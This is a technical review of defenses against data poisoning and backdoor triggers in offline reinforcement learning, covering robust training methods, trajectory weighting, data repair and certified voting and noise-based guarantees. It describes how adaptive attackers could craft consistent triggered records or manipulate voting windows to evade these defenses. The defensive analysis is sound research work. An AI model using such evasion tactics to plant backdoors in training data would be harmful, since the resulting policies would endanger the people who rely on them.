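Yang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the Huber loss recovers the correct Q-values even when the errors in the targets have infinite variance. But the proof assumes that the errors average to zero, as a faulty sensor's might, so it doesn't cover an attacker who pushes every target in the same direction.

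The third change is that RIQL trains three or five Q-networks and uses a quantile, a chosen position in their ranked estimates, whereas IQL takes the lower of two estimates. If five networks estimate 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12, the 0.25 quantile is 8 and the 0.1 quantile is 6.8. If all five estimate 9, every quantile is 9. Disagreement therefore lowers a recorded action's value, and the policy gives that action less weight when copying. Yang and colleagues measured a larger penalty for corrupted records than for clean ones.

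### Gains over IQL

The table gives D4RL scores on the medium-replay datasets, averaged over the three walking robots, with 30% of transitions altered. Each pair lists the score under random corruption first, then the score under adversarial corruption.

| Corrupted field | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| States | 33.5 / 34.4 | 39.4 / 52.2 |
| Actions | 63.3 / 31.0 | 72.7 / 53.8 |
| Rewards | 59.1 / 57.8 | 70.5 / 65.0 |
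| Next states | 18.6 / 9.3 | 57.6 / 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6 / 33.1 | 60.0 / 56.2 |

RIQL helped with every type of corruption, most of all with corrupted next states. When Yang and colleagues corrupted all four fields and removed one part of RIQL at a time, removing the Huber loss hurt performance most. RIQL added little training time, with each round taking 9.2 seconds compared with 8.7 for IQL.

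When Yang and colleagues raised the limit on adversarial changes to the actions from one standard deviation to two, RIQL's score fell from 66.1 to 7.9 on Walker2d and from 63.6 to 23.8 on Hopper.

The scores in the table also depend on information that a developer would lack. Yang and colleagues used different settings for each robot and each corrupted field, with Huber thresholds from 0.1 to 3. The best threshold was generally 0.1 for corrupted states and actions and 1 for corrupted next states. One combination, with five networks, a quantile of 0.1 and a threshold of 1, was best or nearly best when all four fields were corrupted. A developer who does not know what an attacker changed could start with those settings.

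### Weighting trajectories by their resemblance to trusted data

RIQL needs no trusted data. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, assume that the developer also has a set of trajectories known to be clean, such as recordings made under supervision when engineers first installed a machine. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer trains a classifier to distinguish trusted trajectories from those in the main dataset. For each trajectory, it outputs a number d between 0 and 1, which is higher if the trajectory resembles the trusted ones.
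2. Each trajectory in the main dataset receives the weight d/(1 − d), limited to between 0.001 and 2. A trajectory with d = 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with d = 0.1 has a weight of 0.11.
3. The developer trains a policy by behavior cloning on the main dataset, multiplying each trajectory's loss by its weight. The trusted trajectories affect only the weights.

The ratio d/(1 − d) estimates a trajectory's probability under clean behavior divided by its probability in the mixed dataset. If a share α of the trajectories is poisoned, the correct weight for a clean trajectory can be as high as 1/(1 − α), which compensates for the lower weight given to poisoned ones.

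Pandian and Baheri prove a bound on the difference between the weighted loss and the loss on clean data, and describe it as independent of the contamination rate α. This holds only if the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − α). Their limit of 2 is high enough for contamination of up to 50%, but 60% would require a limit of 2.5. The bound also grows with the classifier's error. It applies to the average training loss, so it gives no guarantee about any particular action.

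They tested weighted behavior cloning on D4RL tasks with the three walking robots and a four-legged robot, poisoning between 20% and 100% of the trajectories. The trusted set was 20% of the expert trajectories, which is more than many developers could verify by hand. Weighted behavior cloning kept over 80% of its performance on clean data with up to 60% of trajectories poisoned. Ordinary behavior cloning lost about 0.8 percentage points for each point of contamination, so it would have kept about 52% at 60% contamination.

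One result casts doubt on the experiment. When every HalfCheetah trajectory contained poisoned actions, the weighted policy still earned a return of more than 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary behavior cloning, even though the dataset had no clean trajectories for the weights to favor. That return is also more than twice the 4,700 that CQL earned on clean HalfCheetah medium data in Gong and colleagues' study, although Pandian and Baheri say they used medium data too. Expert trajectories may have entered the policy's training, so the 80% figure needs independent replication.

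### Whether the attackers adapted to the defense

Pandian and Baheri did not test an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the poisoning to get past it. Their attacks reversed the sign of positive rewards, added random noise to states or actions, or shuffled the next states in the later part of a trajectory. The action noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 times the typical action range, so a classifier could easily detect it.

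An adaptive attacker would make poisoned trajectories resemble the trusted ones. For example, in Zhang and colleagues' attack on industrial robot arms, only a short segment of each poisoned demonstration differed from normal, so a classifier that scores whole trajectories might give the demonstration a high weight. Pandian and Kshetri (2026) acknowledge in *dataRLsec* that the method could have difficulty with very finely modeled attacks.

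The adversarial tests of RIQL were not adaptive either, because Yang and colleagues based the changes to states, actions and next states on the Q-values of a separate EDAC agent rather than RIQL's own. An attacker who targeted RIQL could instead look for wrong targets that all its networks agree on.

### Sequence models, uncertain values and repaired data

*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) modifies Decision Transformer to produce Robust Decision Transformer (RDT). During training, RDT randomly drops some of the network's internal features so that it depends less on any one input. It also multiplies the loss on each recorded action by exp(−βe²), where e is the prediction error and β is a setting. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.99 and an error of 2 gives a weight of 0.02. If an error is far outside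 the usual range, RDT replaces the recorded action with its own prediction. It treats rewards the same way.

RDT's main advantage appears when data are scarce. Xu, Yang and colleagues used 10% of the trajectories for the walking robots, 1% for the Adroit robot hand, and the simulated-kitchen datasets, which were already small. With random corruption, RDT averaged 57.8, Decision Transformer 45.1, behavior cloning 31.1 and RIQL 29.3. But on the full medium-replay datasets, RIQL outscored Decision Transformer by 14 points, so a developer with few trajectories may gain little from RIQL.

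*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TRACER, which estimates a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. TRACER uses Bayesian inference to fit these distributions to the recorded states, actions and rewards. Wider distributions have higher entropy, and TRACER divides part of each record's training loss by the exponential of the entropy, so records with wider distributions have less influence. It then trains the policy by weighted copying, as IQL does.

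With 30% corruption in all four fields, TRACER averaged 24.5 over random and adversarial tests, RIQL 20.3 and IQL 18.3, all low scores. If the corrupted rows were chosen separately for each field, as in Yang and colleagues' mixed tests of RIQL, about 76% of rows contained at least one error. With only one field corrupted, TRACER led RIQL by 1 to 2 points.

Yang, Wang and colleagues also compared the average entropy of 32 corrupted records with that of 32 clean ones. As training progressed, the corrupted group increasingly had the higher average. This supports the weighting, but it does not show that entropy can identify an individual corrupted record.

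A developer can also try to repair the dataset. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It first adds enough noise to every record to hide most of the difference between clean and corrupted ones, then trains a diffusion model on the result. This model estimates how much noise each step contains, given the steps around it, and ADG flags the steps with high estimates. ADG then trains a second model on the remaining steps to repair the flagged ones. Any offline algorithm can learn from the repaired dataset.

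Removing every poisoned record can still leave a developer with a damaged dataset. The ADG researchers deleted every corrupted record from the walking-robot datasets, which is possible only in an experiment where the researchers know which records they altered. Performance still did not fully recover, especially with 10% of the data, and sequence models failed on the incomplete trajectories. ADG's repairs worked about as well as this perfect deletion for algorithms that learn Q-values, and much better for sequence models.

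### Screening by origin, influence and unusual values

The simplest screening method is to check where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Pandian and Kshetri add such a check to weighted behavior cloning. Before training, the program computes a hash (a short code that changes if the file changes) of the trusted trajectories and compares it with a stored hash. They report no measurements of how well this works.

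If the stored hash is missing, the published procedure computes a new one from whatever file is present, so an attacker could avoid detection by altering the trusted data and deleting the old hash. As written, the procedure also aborts training when verification succeeds, which is presumably a mistake. Even a correct hash check, like a version history, cannot show whether the data was already poisoned when it was recorded.

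Influence estimates predict how a trained policy would change if one record counted slightly more. *ATHENA* (2026) applies them to the robot model π0 and gives the classical formula for the effect of a training record z on a measured quantity f:

−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the record's training loss, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the model's parameters. *CUPID* (2025) uses test runs of the policy to estimate how each demonstration influences the expected return, then removes the harmful demonstrations. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) also selects demonstrations by influence, and normalizes the gradients to make the estimates more stable.

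All three works aim to improve ordinary performance and don't present influence estimates as a defense against poisoning. The estimates might identify demonstrations that lower the return in every episode. A backdoor is harder to find because the trigger is absent from ordinary test runs, so poisoned demonstrations may appear harmless or even useful. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned traces improved the model's ordinary performance, so this kind of screening could have favored keeping them.

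Researchers have tested outlier detection more directly on poisoned data, with mixed results against both BAFFLE and the attack on policy evaluation by Lobo and colleagues. Pandian and Baheri's classifier has been tested on whole poisoned trajectories, but only with the conspicuous changes described above. Qiu and colleagues call for defenses beyond simple outlier detection, such as robust value estimation and models of the environment that account for uncertainty.

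### Why resistance to noise may not stop a trigger

The training methods mostly reduce the influence of records that stand out because they have an extreme target, a large prediction error or an uncertain value, or because they don't resemble trusted data. Random errors tend to stand out because they conflict with the clean records and with one another.

Triggered records can be consistent with one another. Suppose 100 images in a driving log contain the same white square, and each is paired with a hard turn and a reward within the normal range. Once the network can distinguish these images from the rest, it can predict the turn accurately, and RDT's weight for those records approaches 1. The Huber loss would not help either, because if all ten targets for a triggered state are 110, the estimate settles at 110.

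RDT might still block some triggers. Early in training, the network would predict straight steering for the triggered images, so those examples would have large errors and receive small weights, and the policy might never learn the hard turn. An attacker who knew this could record a milder turn, which would produce a smaller error and keep more of its weight. CS-GBA, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a similar tactic against pessimistic algorithms.

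Results for ordinary algorithms also suggest that tests with random noise poorly predict how well an algorithm resists triggers. Random errors in the actions barely changed behavior cloning's score, but BAFFLE's trigger cut its performance by more than half on average, even though BAFFLE altered a smaller share of the data. IQL tolerated random corruption better than CQL on average, but lost slightly more performance to the trigger.

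BAFFLE lowered average returns only slightly when the trigger was absent, so a defense could score well in a normal simulator while leaving the backdoor in place. Yang and colleagues evaluated RIQL in a normal simulator, as did Pandian and Baheri with weighted behavior cloning. Xu, Yang and colleagues also tested RDT with disturbed observations after deployment, but they had not trained the policy to respond to those disturbances with a harmful action.

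To test a defense against triggers, researchers would have to plant a backdoor, train with the defense, and compare the policy's returns with and without the trigger. They would then have to repeat the test with an attacker who knows the defense. A developer who tunes the defense to maximize ordinary return learns nothing about how the policy responds to a trigger.

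## Certified robustness by splitting the dataset and voting

RIQL and the other training methods can reduce the damage from poisoned data, but an attacker who knows the method may find a way around it. A certified defense comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first such defense for offline RL whose guarantees a developer can compute for an actual policy. The developer splits the dataset into parts, trains a separate policy on each part, and has the policies vote on every action.

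### From classifiers to policies

The method comes from image classification. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides a training set into non-overlapping parts, trains a classifier on each, and outputs the label with the most votes. Each inserted image enters only one part, so it can affect only one classifier's vote. The method guaranteed the labels of at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

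COPA does the same with trajectories, using a hash of each trajectory's contents to assign it to one of u parts. In the Atari experiments, the hash is the sum of all pixel values in all frames, and the remainder after dividing by u gives the part. The developer then trains one subpolicy on each part with an ordinary offline algorithm.

The assignment must depend only on the trajectory itself. If the developer instead assigned trajectories to parts in rotation, an attacker who inserted one at the top of the file would move every later trajectory into a different part and could change all the subpolicies at once. With a hash, the other trajectories stay where they are. Training must also produce the same subpolicy from the same data, which for neural networks means fixing the random seeds. Otherwise, a subpolicy's vote could change even though nobody had touched its data.

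The hash does not have to be secret. An attacker who knows it can adjust a trajectory until it lands in a chosen part, but the proof already assumes that every added trajectory corrupts a different subpolicy and makes it vote exactly as the attacker wants.

### A vote among 50 subpolicies

Suppose 50 subpolicies vote on what a car should do at a crossing. 34 vote for "brake", 12 for "continue" and 4 for "change lanes", so the car brakes. An attacker can change the outcome with the fewest altered votes by turning "brake" votes into "continue" votes, since each change narrows the gap by two. After 11 changes, the vote is tied at 23 each. If ties go to "brake", the car still brakes, and the tolerable poisoning threshold (the largest alteration of the dataset under which the certificate still guarantees the same action) is 11. If ties go to "continue", the threshold is 10.

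In general, if action a wins with nₐ votes, the threshold is

K̄ = ⌊(nₐ − max(nₐ′ + tₐ′)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all other actions a′, and tₐ′ is 1 if a′ would win a tie against a and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. In the example, this gives 22/2 = 11 or 21/2 = 10.5, which rounds down to 10.

COPA measures the size of an attack by the number of trajectories that appear in only one of the clean and poisoned datasets (their symmetric difference). Adding or deleting a trajectory counts as one change, while replacing one counts as two, because the old trajectory disappears from its part and the new one may land in another, so a single replacement can corrupt two subpolicies. A threshold of 10 or 11 therefore covers five replaced trajectories. Liu and colleagues count a replacement as one change, so COPA's thresholds must be halved to compare them with theirs.

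This way of counting is sometimes too cautious. The Atari hash depends only on the frames, so editing a trajectory's rewards or actions leaves it in the same part and can corrupt only one subpolicy. Against such edits, the same vote would tolerate 10 or 11 altered trajectories.

A guarantee that counts whole trajectories helps against an attacker who fabricates a few episodes, but not against one who makes small edits throughout the dataset. BAFFLE's random edits change nearly every long trajectory, far more than COPA could certify against.

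The theorem starts from a clean dataset, which a developer may not have, but the argument also works starting from a poisoned one. If subpolicies trained on a possibly poisoned dataset vote 34 to 12 for braking, then any dataset within 10 changes of it would also have led to braking. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made at most 10 changes. A developer can therefore calculate the threshold from the votes alone, without knowing whether an attack took place.

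Voting can also stop a backdoor. *Deep Partition Aggregation* concerns classifiers, and *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the method's guarantee extends to triggers, as long as the trigger would not work on a model trained on clean data. In the driving example, the subpolicies would vote on the image containing the trigger, and an attacker who added ten trajectories would control at most ten of the 50 votes.

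Wu and colleagues prove that the threshold is tight, meaning that an attack with one more change succeeds against at least one learning algorithm. The algorithm in their proof finds the most similar recorded state and copies the action with the highest reward, so a single added trajectory with an enormous reward can control a subpolicy. Practical algorithms are harder to control because one trajectory among thousands may not change a subpolicy's vote, so a real attacker may need to make many more changes than the threshold.

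### Voting over several recent states

The vote is least robust in what Wu and colleagues call bottleneck states, where the subpolicies disagree. In Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and one wrong movement as the ball arrives can lose the ball. An attacker would do best to target such moments.

Wu and colleagues' basic rule, PARL (per-state partition aggregation), uses only the votes for the current state. Their alternative, TPARL (temporal partition aggregation), adds up the votes from the last W states, which can strengthen a close vote if the right action rarely changes from one step to the next.

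They illustrate the difference with six subpolicies and two actions, which could be "brake" and "continue". In the current state, the vote is three to three, and "brake" wins the tie. Under PARL, corrupting one subpolicy can change the action, so the threshold is 0. TPARL counts votes over the last seven states, where "brake" has 36 and "continue" has 6. Corrupting a subpolicy that had always voted "brake" can shift the margin by 14, since "brake" loses seven votes and "continue" gains seven. Two such subpolicies can shift it by 28, less than the margin of 30, but three can shift it by 42, so TPARL's threshold is 2.

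The exact calculation takes account of how each subpolicy voted. The most that subpolicy i can shift the margin between the winning action a and a rival a′ is

hᵢ = W + (its votes for a) − (its votes for a′).

The program sorts these values from largest to smallest and counts how many it can add up before the sum exceeds the margin. It repeats this for every rival and takes the lowest count as the threshold. Assuming that every subpolicy can shift the margin by 2W would be simpler but can give a lower threshold. Suppose W = 5 and three subpolicies each voted for a in four states and for a′ in one, so the margin is 9. Each can shift it by 8, so the threshold is 1, but the simpler calculation uses a shift of 10 and gives 0.

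A fixed window makes the policy slow to react. Suppose a car's policy adds up the votes from the four most recent states, and a child steps into the road. All 50 subpolicies switch from "continue" to "brake", but votes from the three earlier states keep the total at 150 to 50 for "continue", so the car brakes one or two steps late. On the first of these steps, TPARL's threshold for "continue" is 16, so the certificate guarantees the wrong action against up to 16 changes. The threshold measures how much poisoning the choice of action can withstand, regardless of whether the action is good.

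At each step, DPARL (dynamic temporal partition aggregation) chooses the window, up to a maximum length, with the largest average margin per state. In the example with the child, the current state has a margin of 50, while a window of four states has an average margin of 25, so DPARL uses the current state alone and the car brakes at once.

But an attacker can also manipulate the choice of window. In the example with six subpolicies, DPARL picks a window of eight states. If the attacker corrupts two subpolicies so that they always vote "continue", the current state has five votes for "continue" and one for "brake", which gives a window of that state alone the largest average margin. DPARL switches to that window and the car continues. Its threshold is therefore 1, compared with TPARL's 2.

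### A lower bound on the return

The per-state certificate covers one action at a time. If the environment is deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result, a poisoned policy repeats the clean policy's whole episode as long as the number of changes stays within the lowest threshold along the way. With more changes, the policy may take a different action somewhere and reach states the clean policy never visited. COPA's second certificate covers these cases with a lower bound on the return, here the undiscounted sum of rewards. A search program computes the bound as follows:

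1. It runs the clean policy and records the return, which is the bound for zero changes.
2. It finds the smallest number of changes, K, that could alter the action in at least one state it has visited.
3. It tries each newly possible action in the simulator and follows the episode to its end, branching again wherever K changes allow more than one action.
4. The lowest return on any branch is the bound for K changes. The program then moves to the next larger K that adds an action.

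In the vote at the crossing, where ties go to "brake", the tree has one branch for up to 11 changes. "Continue" becomes possible at 12 changes and "change lanes" at 16.

Comparing an action only with the current winner can make the tree larger than necessary. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes, and the attacker can make five changes. By taking five votes from the leader, the third action would beat it by 6 to 5. But the second action would still have 9 votes, so the third cannot win. For PARL, Wu and colleagues calculate exactly which actions an attacker could force. The other voting rules are harder to analyze:

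| Voting rule | Threshold for one action | Set of actions an attacker could force |
|---|---|---|
| PARL | tight | tight |
| TPARL | tight | valid, but finding the smallest set is NP-complete |
| DPARL | valid but not tight | valid, exact calculation an open problem |

A valid set includes every action the attacker could force but may include others, which can make the bound on the return lower than necessary. Wu and colleagues suggest that the NP-completeness result also makes TPARL harder to attack, because an attacker who wants a particular action has to solve the same problem. The protection is limited because the result concerns the worst case, and an attacker who would accept any wrong action has an efficient method.

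Even with exact sets, the bound may be lower than any return an attacker could cause. The search lets the attacker corrupt whichever K subpolicies are most useful in each state, but a real attacker poisons the dataset once and has to use the same corrupted subpolicies throughout the episode.

The tree can grow exponentially with episode length. If three actions are possible at each of 30 steps, there are about 200 trillion sequences. When rewards are never negative, the program can abandon a branch once its return reaches the lowest total found so far, but the search still takes exponential time in the worst case. Wu and colleagues therefore limited the search to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout, although Atari episodes can last tens of thousands of steps.

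The search also assumes a fixed starting state and a deterministic environment. If other drivers behave unpredictably, the same action can lead to many next states, and each would need its own branch. Wu and colleagues propose sampling the likely next states, but the guarantee would then hold only with high probability. Liu and colleagues object that the existing certificate covers specific, repeatable trajectories but not a policy's average performance. The certificate also requires a simulator, which many developers who use offline RL do not have.

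### Thresholds in Freeway, Breakout and Highway

Wu and colleagues tested COPA in two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and in Highway, a driving simulator with 30-step episodes. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road and usually needs only to keep moving forward. They trained the subpolicies with DQN, a standard form of Q-learning, and with QR-DQN and C51, which estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. TPARL used a window of four states, and DPARL used a window of at most five.

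The table shows the average threshold over all steps in 20 episodes, with Atari episodes limited to 1,000 steps.

| Environment and algorithm | 30 parts, PARL | 50 parts, PARL | 50 parts, TPARL | 50 parts, DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 9.9 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Freeway, QR-DQN | 9.9 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| Freeway, C51 | 9.6 | 16.8 | 17.1 | 17.6 |
| Breakout, DQN | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
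| Breakout, QR-DQN | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Breakout, C51 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Highway, DQN | 4.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Highway, QR-DQN | 4.2 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Highway, C51 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The environment had the largest effect on the threshold. The maximum is 25, reached when all 50 subpolicies agree. The average was about two-thirds of that in Freeway but less than a tenth in Breakout. A typical step tolerated about eight replaced trajectories in Freeway, three in Highway and one in Breakout. These averages can hide weak steps, and in Breakout an attacker needs to change the action only at the few moments when the ball reaches the paddle.

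Splitting the dataset into 50 parts instead of 30 raised the thresholds in Freeway and Highway by 56% to 76%, close to the 67% increase in the number of votes. The subpolicies agreed about as often as before, so most of the gain came from having more subpolicies.

Wu and colleagues conclude that QR-DQN and C51 consistently outperform DQN, based on the share of steps that reach each threshold. The averages only partly support this. In Freeway under PARL, the three algorithms have almost identical averages. In Highway, under all three voting rules, C51 has the highest average but QR-DQN has a lower average than DQN.

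Adding votes from earlier states helped only in Freeway, where neighboring states usually require the same action. Even there, it raised the average threshold by at most 0.8, although the gain could be larger in bottleneck states. In Highway, the DQN policy under PARL changed its action in 56% of steps, so earlier votes were often out of date.

The bounds on the return followed a similar pattern. QR-DQN and C51 nearly always had higher bounds than DQN, 50 parts gave higher bounds than 30, and the Freeway policies tolerated the most poisoning. TPARL and DPARL consistently beat PARL in Freeway but not in the other environments. DPARL sometimes did worse than TPARL, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its window, which an attacker can manipulate, or to its looser set of possible actions.

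The short episodes make these bounds less informative. With PARL and 50 DQN subpolicies, the return without poisoning was 4 in Freeway, 2 in Breakout and 28.31 in Highway. Breakout scores are whole numbers and never fall, so a bound below 2 can only be 1 or 0. The Highway result is more informative because it covers a full episode.

### The cost of splitting the data

Each subpolicy learns from only a fraction of the dataset, so the combined policy may perform worse than one trained on all of it, even without an attack. The table compares average returns for DQN with the dataset split into 50 parts.

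| Environment | One policy, all data | PARL | TPARL | DPARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 22.5 |

PARL lowered the average return slightly in Freeway and not at all in Highway. In Breakout, the average return fell by more than a third, but the single policy's returns had a standard deviation of 117 over 20 episodes, so the size of this loss is uncertain. TPARL clearly did worse in Breakout, where its return fell from 37.9 with a window of two states to 25.9 with three and 15.0 with four. Its average threshold there was nearly as high as PARL's, but applied to the actions of a much poorer policy.

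COPA also needs one training run per part. In the Atari games, each subpolicy trained for as many steps as the single policy, so 50 parts took about 50 times the computation, though the runs can be done in parallel. A few Freeway subpolicies failed to learn, which leaves fewer useful votes. After training, every subpolicy has to process every state. With DPARL and 50 subpolicies, a Freeway episode of up to 1,000 steps took 79 seconds, versus 2.5 for a single policy. In Breakout, it took 108 seconds instead of 2.

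Actions must also be discrete, because votes are counted together only if subpolicies choose exactly the same action. Most of the published attacks use the walking robots in D4RL, which have continuous actions, so COPA cannot be tested directly against those attacks. A developer could divide steering angles into ranges, but similar angles might then fall into different ranges and split the vote.

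The highest threshold at any step was about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in Freeway and 0.01% of the 209,049 in Breakout. Wu and colleagues point out that certificates for classifiers have similar limits. On a dataset of traffic signs, Levine and Feizi's method tolerated 20 altered images, or 0.05% of the total. The average contributor to Hugging Face's pooled robot collection supplied 0.4% of the data. Someone who supplied that share of the Freeway data would control almost 490 trajectories, about 20 times the highest threshold for that game.

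Splitting the data into more parts would raise the thresholds only if the subpolicies could still learn the task. With 50 parts, each Freeway subpolicy had about 2,400 trajectories. The same split of a LIBERO suite of 500 robot demonstrations would give each subpolicy ten, or one per task.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) eases this tradeoff for classifiers by using each training sample in several of them, whereas COPA uses each trajectory only once. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting among classifiers trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, as long as each classifier learns from as little data as possible. If the same holds for policies, larger gains would have to come from algorithms that need fewer trajectories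 or a different kind of guarantee, such as the one Liu and colleagues obtain by adding noise during training.

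## Certified robustness by training with calibrated noise, and what certificates leave uncovered

COPA limits a trajectory's influence by letting only one subpolicy learn from it. Liu, Cullen and colleagues let every policy learn from the whole dataset and limit each record's influence by adding random noise during training. Their method also works with continuous actions and in unpredictable environments, where COPA does not. It relies on differential privacy, a technique developed to protect the people whose data an algorithm processes.

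### Why privacy also limits poisoning

Suppose a hospital trains a treatment policy on patient records and publishes the policy. An outsider might study it to find out whether a certain patient is in the data. Differential privacy guards against this by adding randomness to training, so that the hospital is almost equally likely to get any given policy whether or not the data includes that patient's record.

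The same property limits an attacker, because if no single record can change the probabilities of the possible policies by much, a false record can't either.

Formally, a training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ by one change and any set S of policies,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ.

S might be the set of policies that accelerate at red lights. If ε is 0.01 and δ is zero, one change to the data can raise the probability of getting such a policy by at most about 1% of its value, for example from 10% to 10.1%. A positive δ allows rare exceptions. The factors multiply when there are several changes, so 100 changes could raise the probability by a factor of up to e, or about 2.7.

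### Training with noise

To protect against altered transitions, the training program repeats four steps:

1. It picks a small random batch of transitions.
2. It computes the gradients and shrinks any that are longer than a limit C, which is called clipping.
3. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise level.
4. It updates the network with the noisy result.

Clipping limits the effect of any one record to a bound set by C, even if the record has a reward of a million. The noise then hides effects up to that bound.

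For trajectory-level protection, the program trains a copy of the network on each selected trajectory, clips the total change from each trajectory, averages the clipped changes and adds noise. The two kinds of protection need separate training runs, and Liu and colleagues leave a single method for both to future work. They train 50 policies per experiment, each with its own random noise.

### A lower bound on the return

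If returns lie between 0 and b, the bound is

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε)(J(clean) − bδ),

where J is the expected return, averaged over the training noise and the randomness of the environment. The values of ε and δ are those for the total number of changes. The proof writes the expected return as the sum, over every level t from 0 to b, of the probability that the return exceeds t. Differential privacy limits how far each of these probabilities can move, and therefore how far their sum can move.

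Suppose the clean return is 90 out of a possible 100, and the differential-privacy parameters for one changed trajectory are ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. For r changed trajectories, the standard group-privacy rule multiplies ε by r and δ by at most r · e^(0.01(r − 1)).

| Changed trajectories | ε | δ | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 81.4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.0008 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.0027 | 33.0 |
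| 200 | 2.0 | 0.0146 | 12.0 |

The guarantee falls to half the clean return when ε reaches about 0.69, which here takes 69 changes.

The main results use a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which measures the combined effect of thousands of noisy steps more precisely. Its bound simplifies to

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ε) · J(clean) · (J(clean)/b)^(1/(α − 1)),

where α is a parameter greater than 1. With ε = 0.5 and α = 11, this gives 54.0 in the example, almost the same as before. The advantage is that the same training run usually has a smaller ε under the more precise calculation.

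The guarantee covers the average over all policies that training might produce, so a developer who deploys only one of the 50 has no guarantee for that one. An average of 54 could mean that 60% of training runs produce a policy that earns 90 and the rest produce one that earns nothing.

The developer also has to estimate the clean return. Liu and colleagues run ten episodes with each of 50 policies and allow for sampling error with an inequality that gives a margin of 0.087b at 99.9% confidence. In the example, subtracting this margin would lower the estimated clean return from 90 to about 81 before any poisoning. The published formula adds the margin instead, presumably because of a misprint. The inequality assumes that all 500 results are independent, but the ten episodes with each policy share one training run. With only 50 independent results, the margin would be 0.28b, so the stated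 confidence may be too high.

A developer whose data may already be poisoned can use the inequality in the other direction. If the trained policies have an average return of 60 and ε is 0.5 for the suspected number of changes, policies trained on clean data would have averaged at most about 99. This bounds how much an attack could have lowered the average return, but it is too loose to show whether one took place.

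### A guarantee for single actions

The method can also certify an action in a particular state. Each action's score is the probability that a noisy training run produces a policy that prefers it. An attack cannot lower the leading action's score below e^(−ε)(score − δ) or raise a rival's above e^ε · score + δ. The leading action is safe as long as its lower bound is above every rival's upper bound.

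The program estimates these scores from the votes of the 50 policies, so it has to allow for chance. In Freeway, which has three actions, even a unanimous vote shows with 99.9% confidence only that the leading action's score is at least 0.85 and that every other score is at most 0.15. If δ is zero, the guarantee holds up to ε = 0.875. If each poisoned trajectory adds 0.01 to ε, the tolerable poisoning threshold is at most 87 trajectories in any state. Training more policies would raise this ceiling. The published results are consistent with such a ceiling, since two different algorithms reached the same highest thresholds in Freeway, 186 transitions at noise level 2 and 200 at noise level 3.

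This certificate needs discrete actions. For a robot with continuous actions, only the bound on the return is available.

The two guarantees also differ on backdoors. The guarantee for single actions, like COPA's, covers observations that contain a trigger. The bound on the return applies to the environment in which the developer measured the clean return, so if no trigger appeared there, the bound does not cover the return when someone presents one.

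### Thresholds compared with COPA's

Liu and colleagues trained their own version of COPA with 50 parts and its basic voting rule. The table shows the results for DQN, with thresholds averaged over all time steps.

| Game and method | Average return | Threshold, transitions | Threshold, trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway, noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
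| Freeway, noise 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | none | 10.1 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout, noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | none | 6.6 |

In Freeway, the noise method is clearly better than COPA. At noise level 2, it earns about the same return and tolerates almost six times as many changed trajectories. Raising the noise from 1 to 3 triples the threshold and lowers the return by less than one point, although even the lowest noise level gives a return 16% below that of ordinary training.

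In Breakout, the lowest noise level certifies less than half as many trajectories as COPA, though with a higher return. At a similar return, the noise method certifies slightly more trajectories than COPA, 7.6 against 6.6. The highest noise level certifies 16.9 trajectories but lowers the return by 30%. For C51, the other algorithm tested, the same level lowers the return from 389.3 to 102.7.

When Liu and colleagues describe their thresholds as about five times larger, they are comparing the highest threshold at any step. For DQN at similar returns, these are 66 against 13 in Freeway and 99 against 25 in Breakout. Liu and colleagues argue that these high values typically occur at critical moments, whereas Wu and colleagues expected low thresholds at such moments, which they called bottleneck states. The averages and maximums can't resolve this disagreement because they don't show which steps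 had which threshold.

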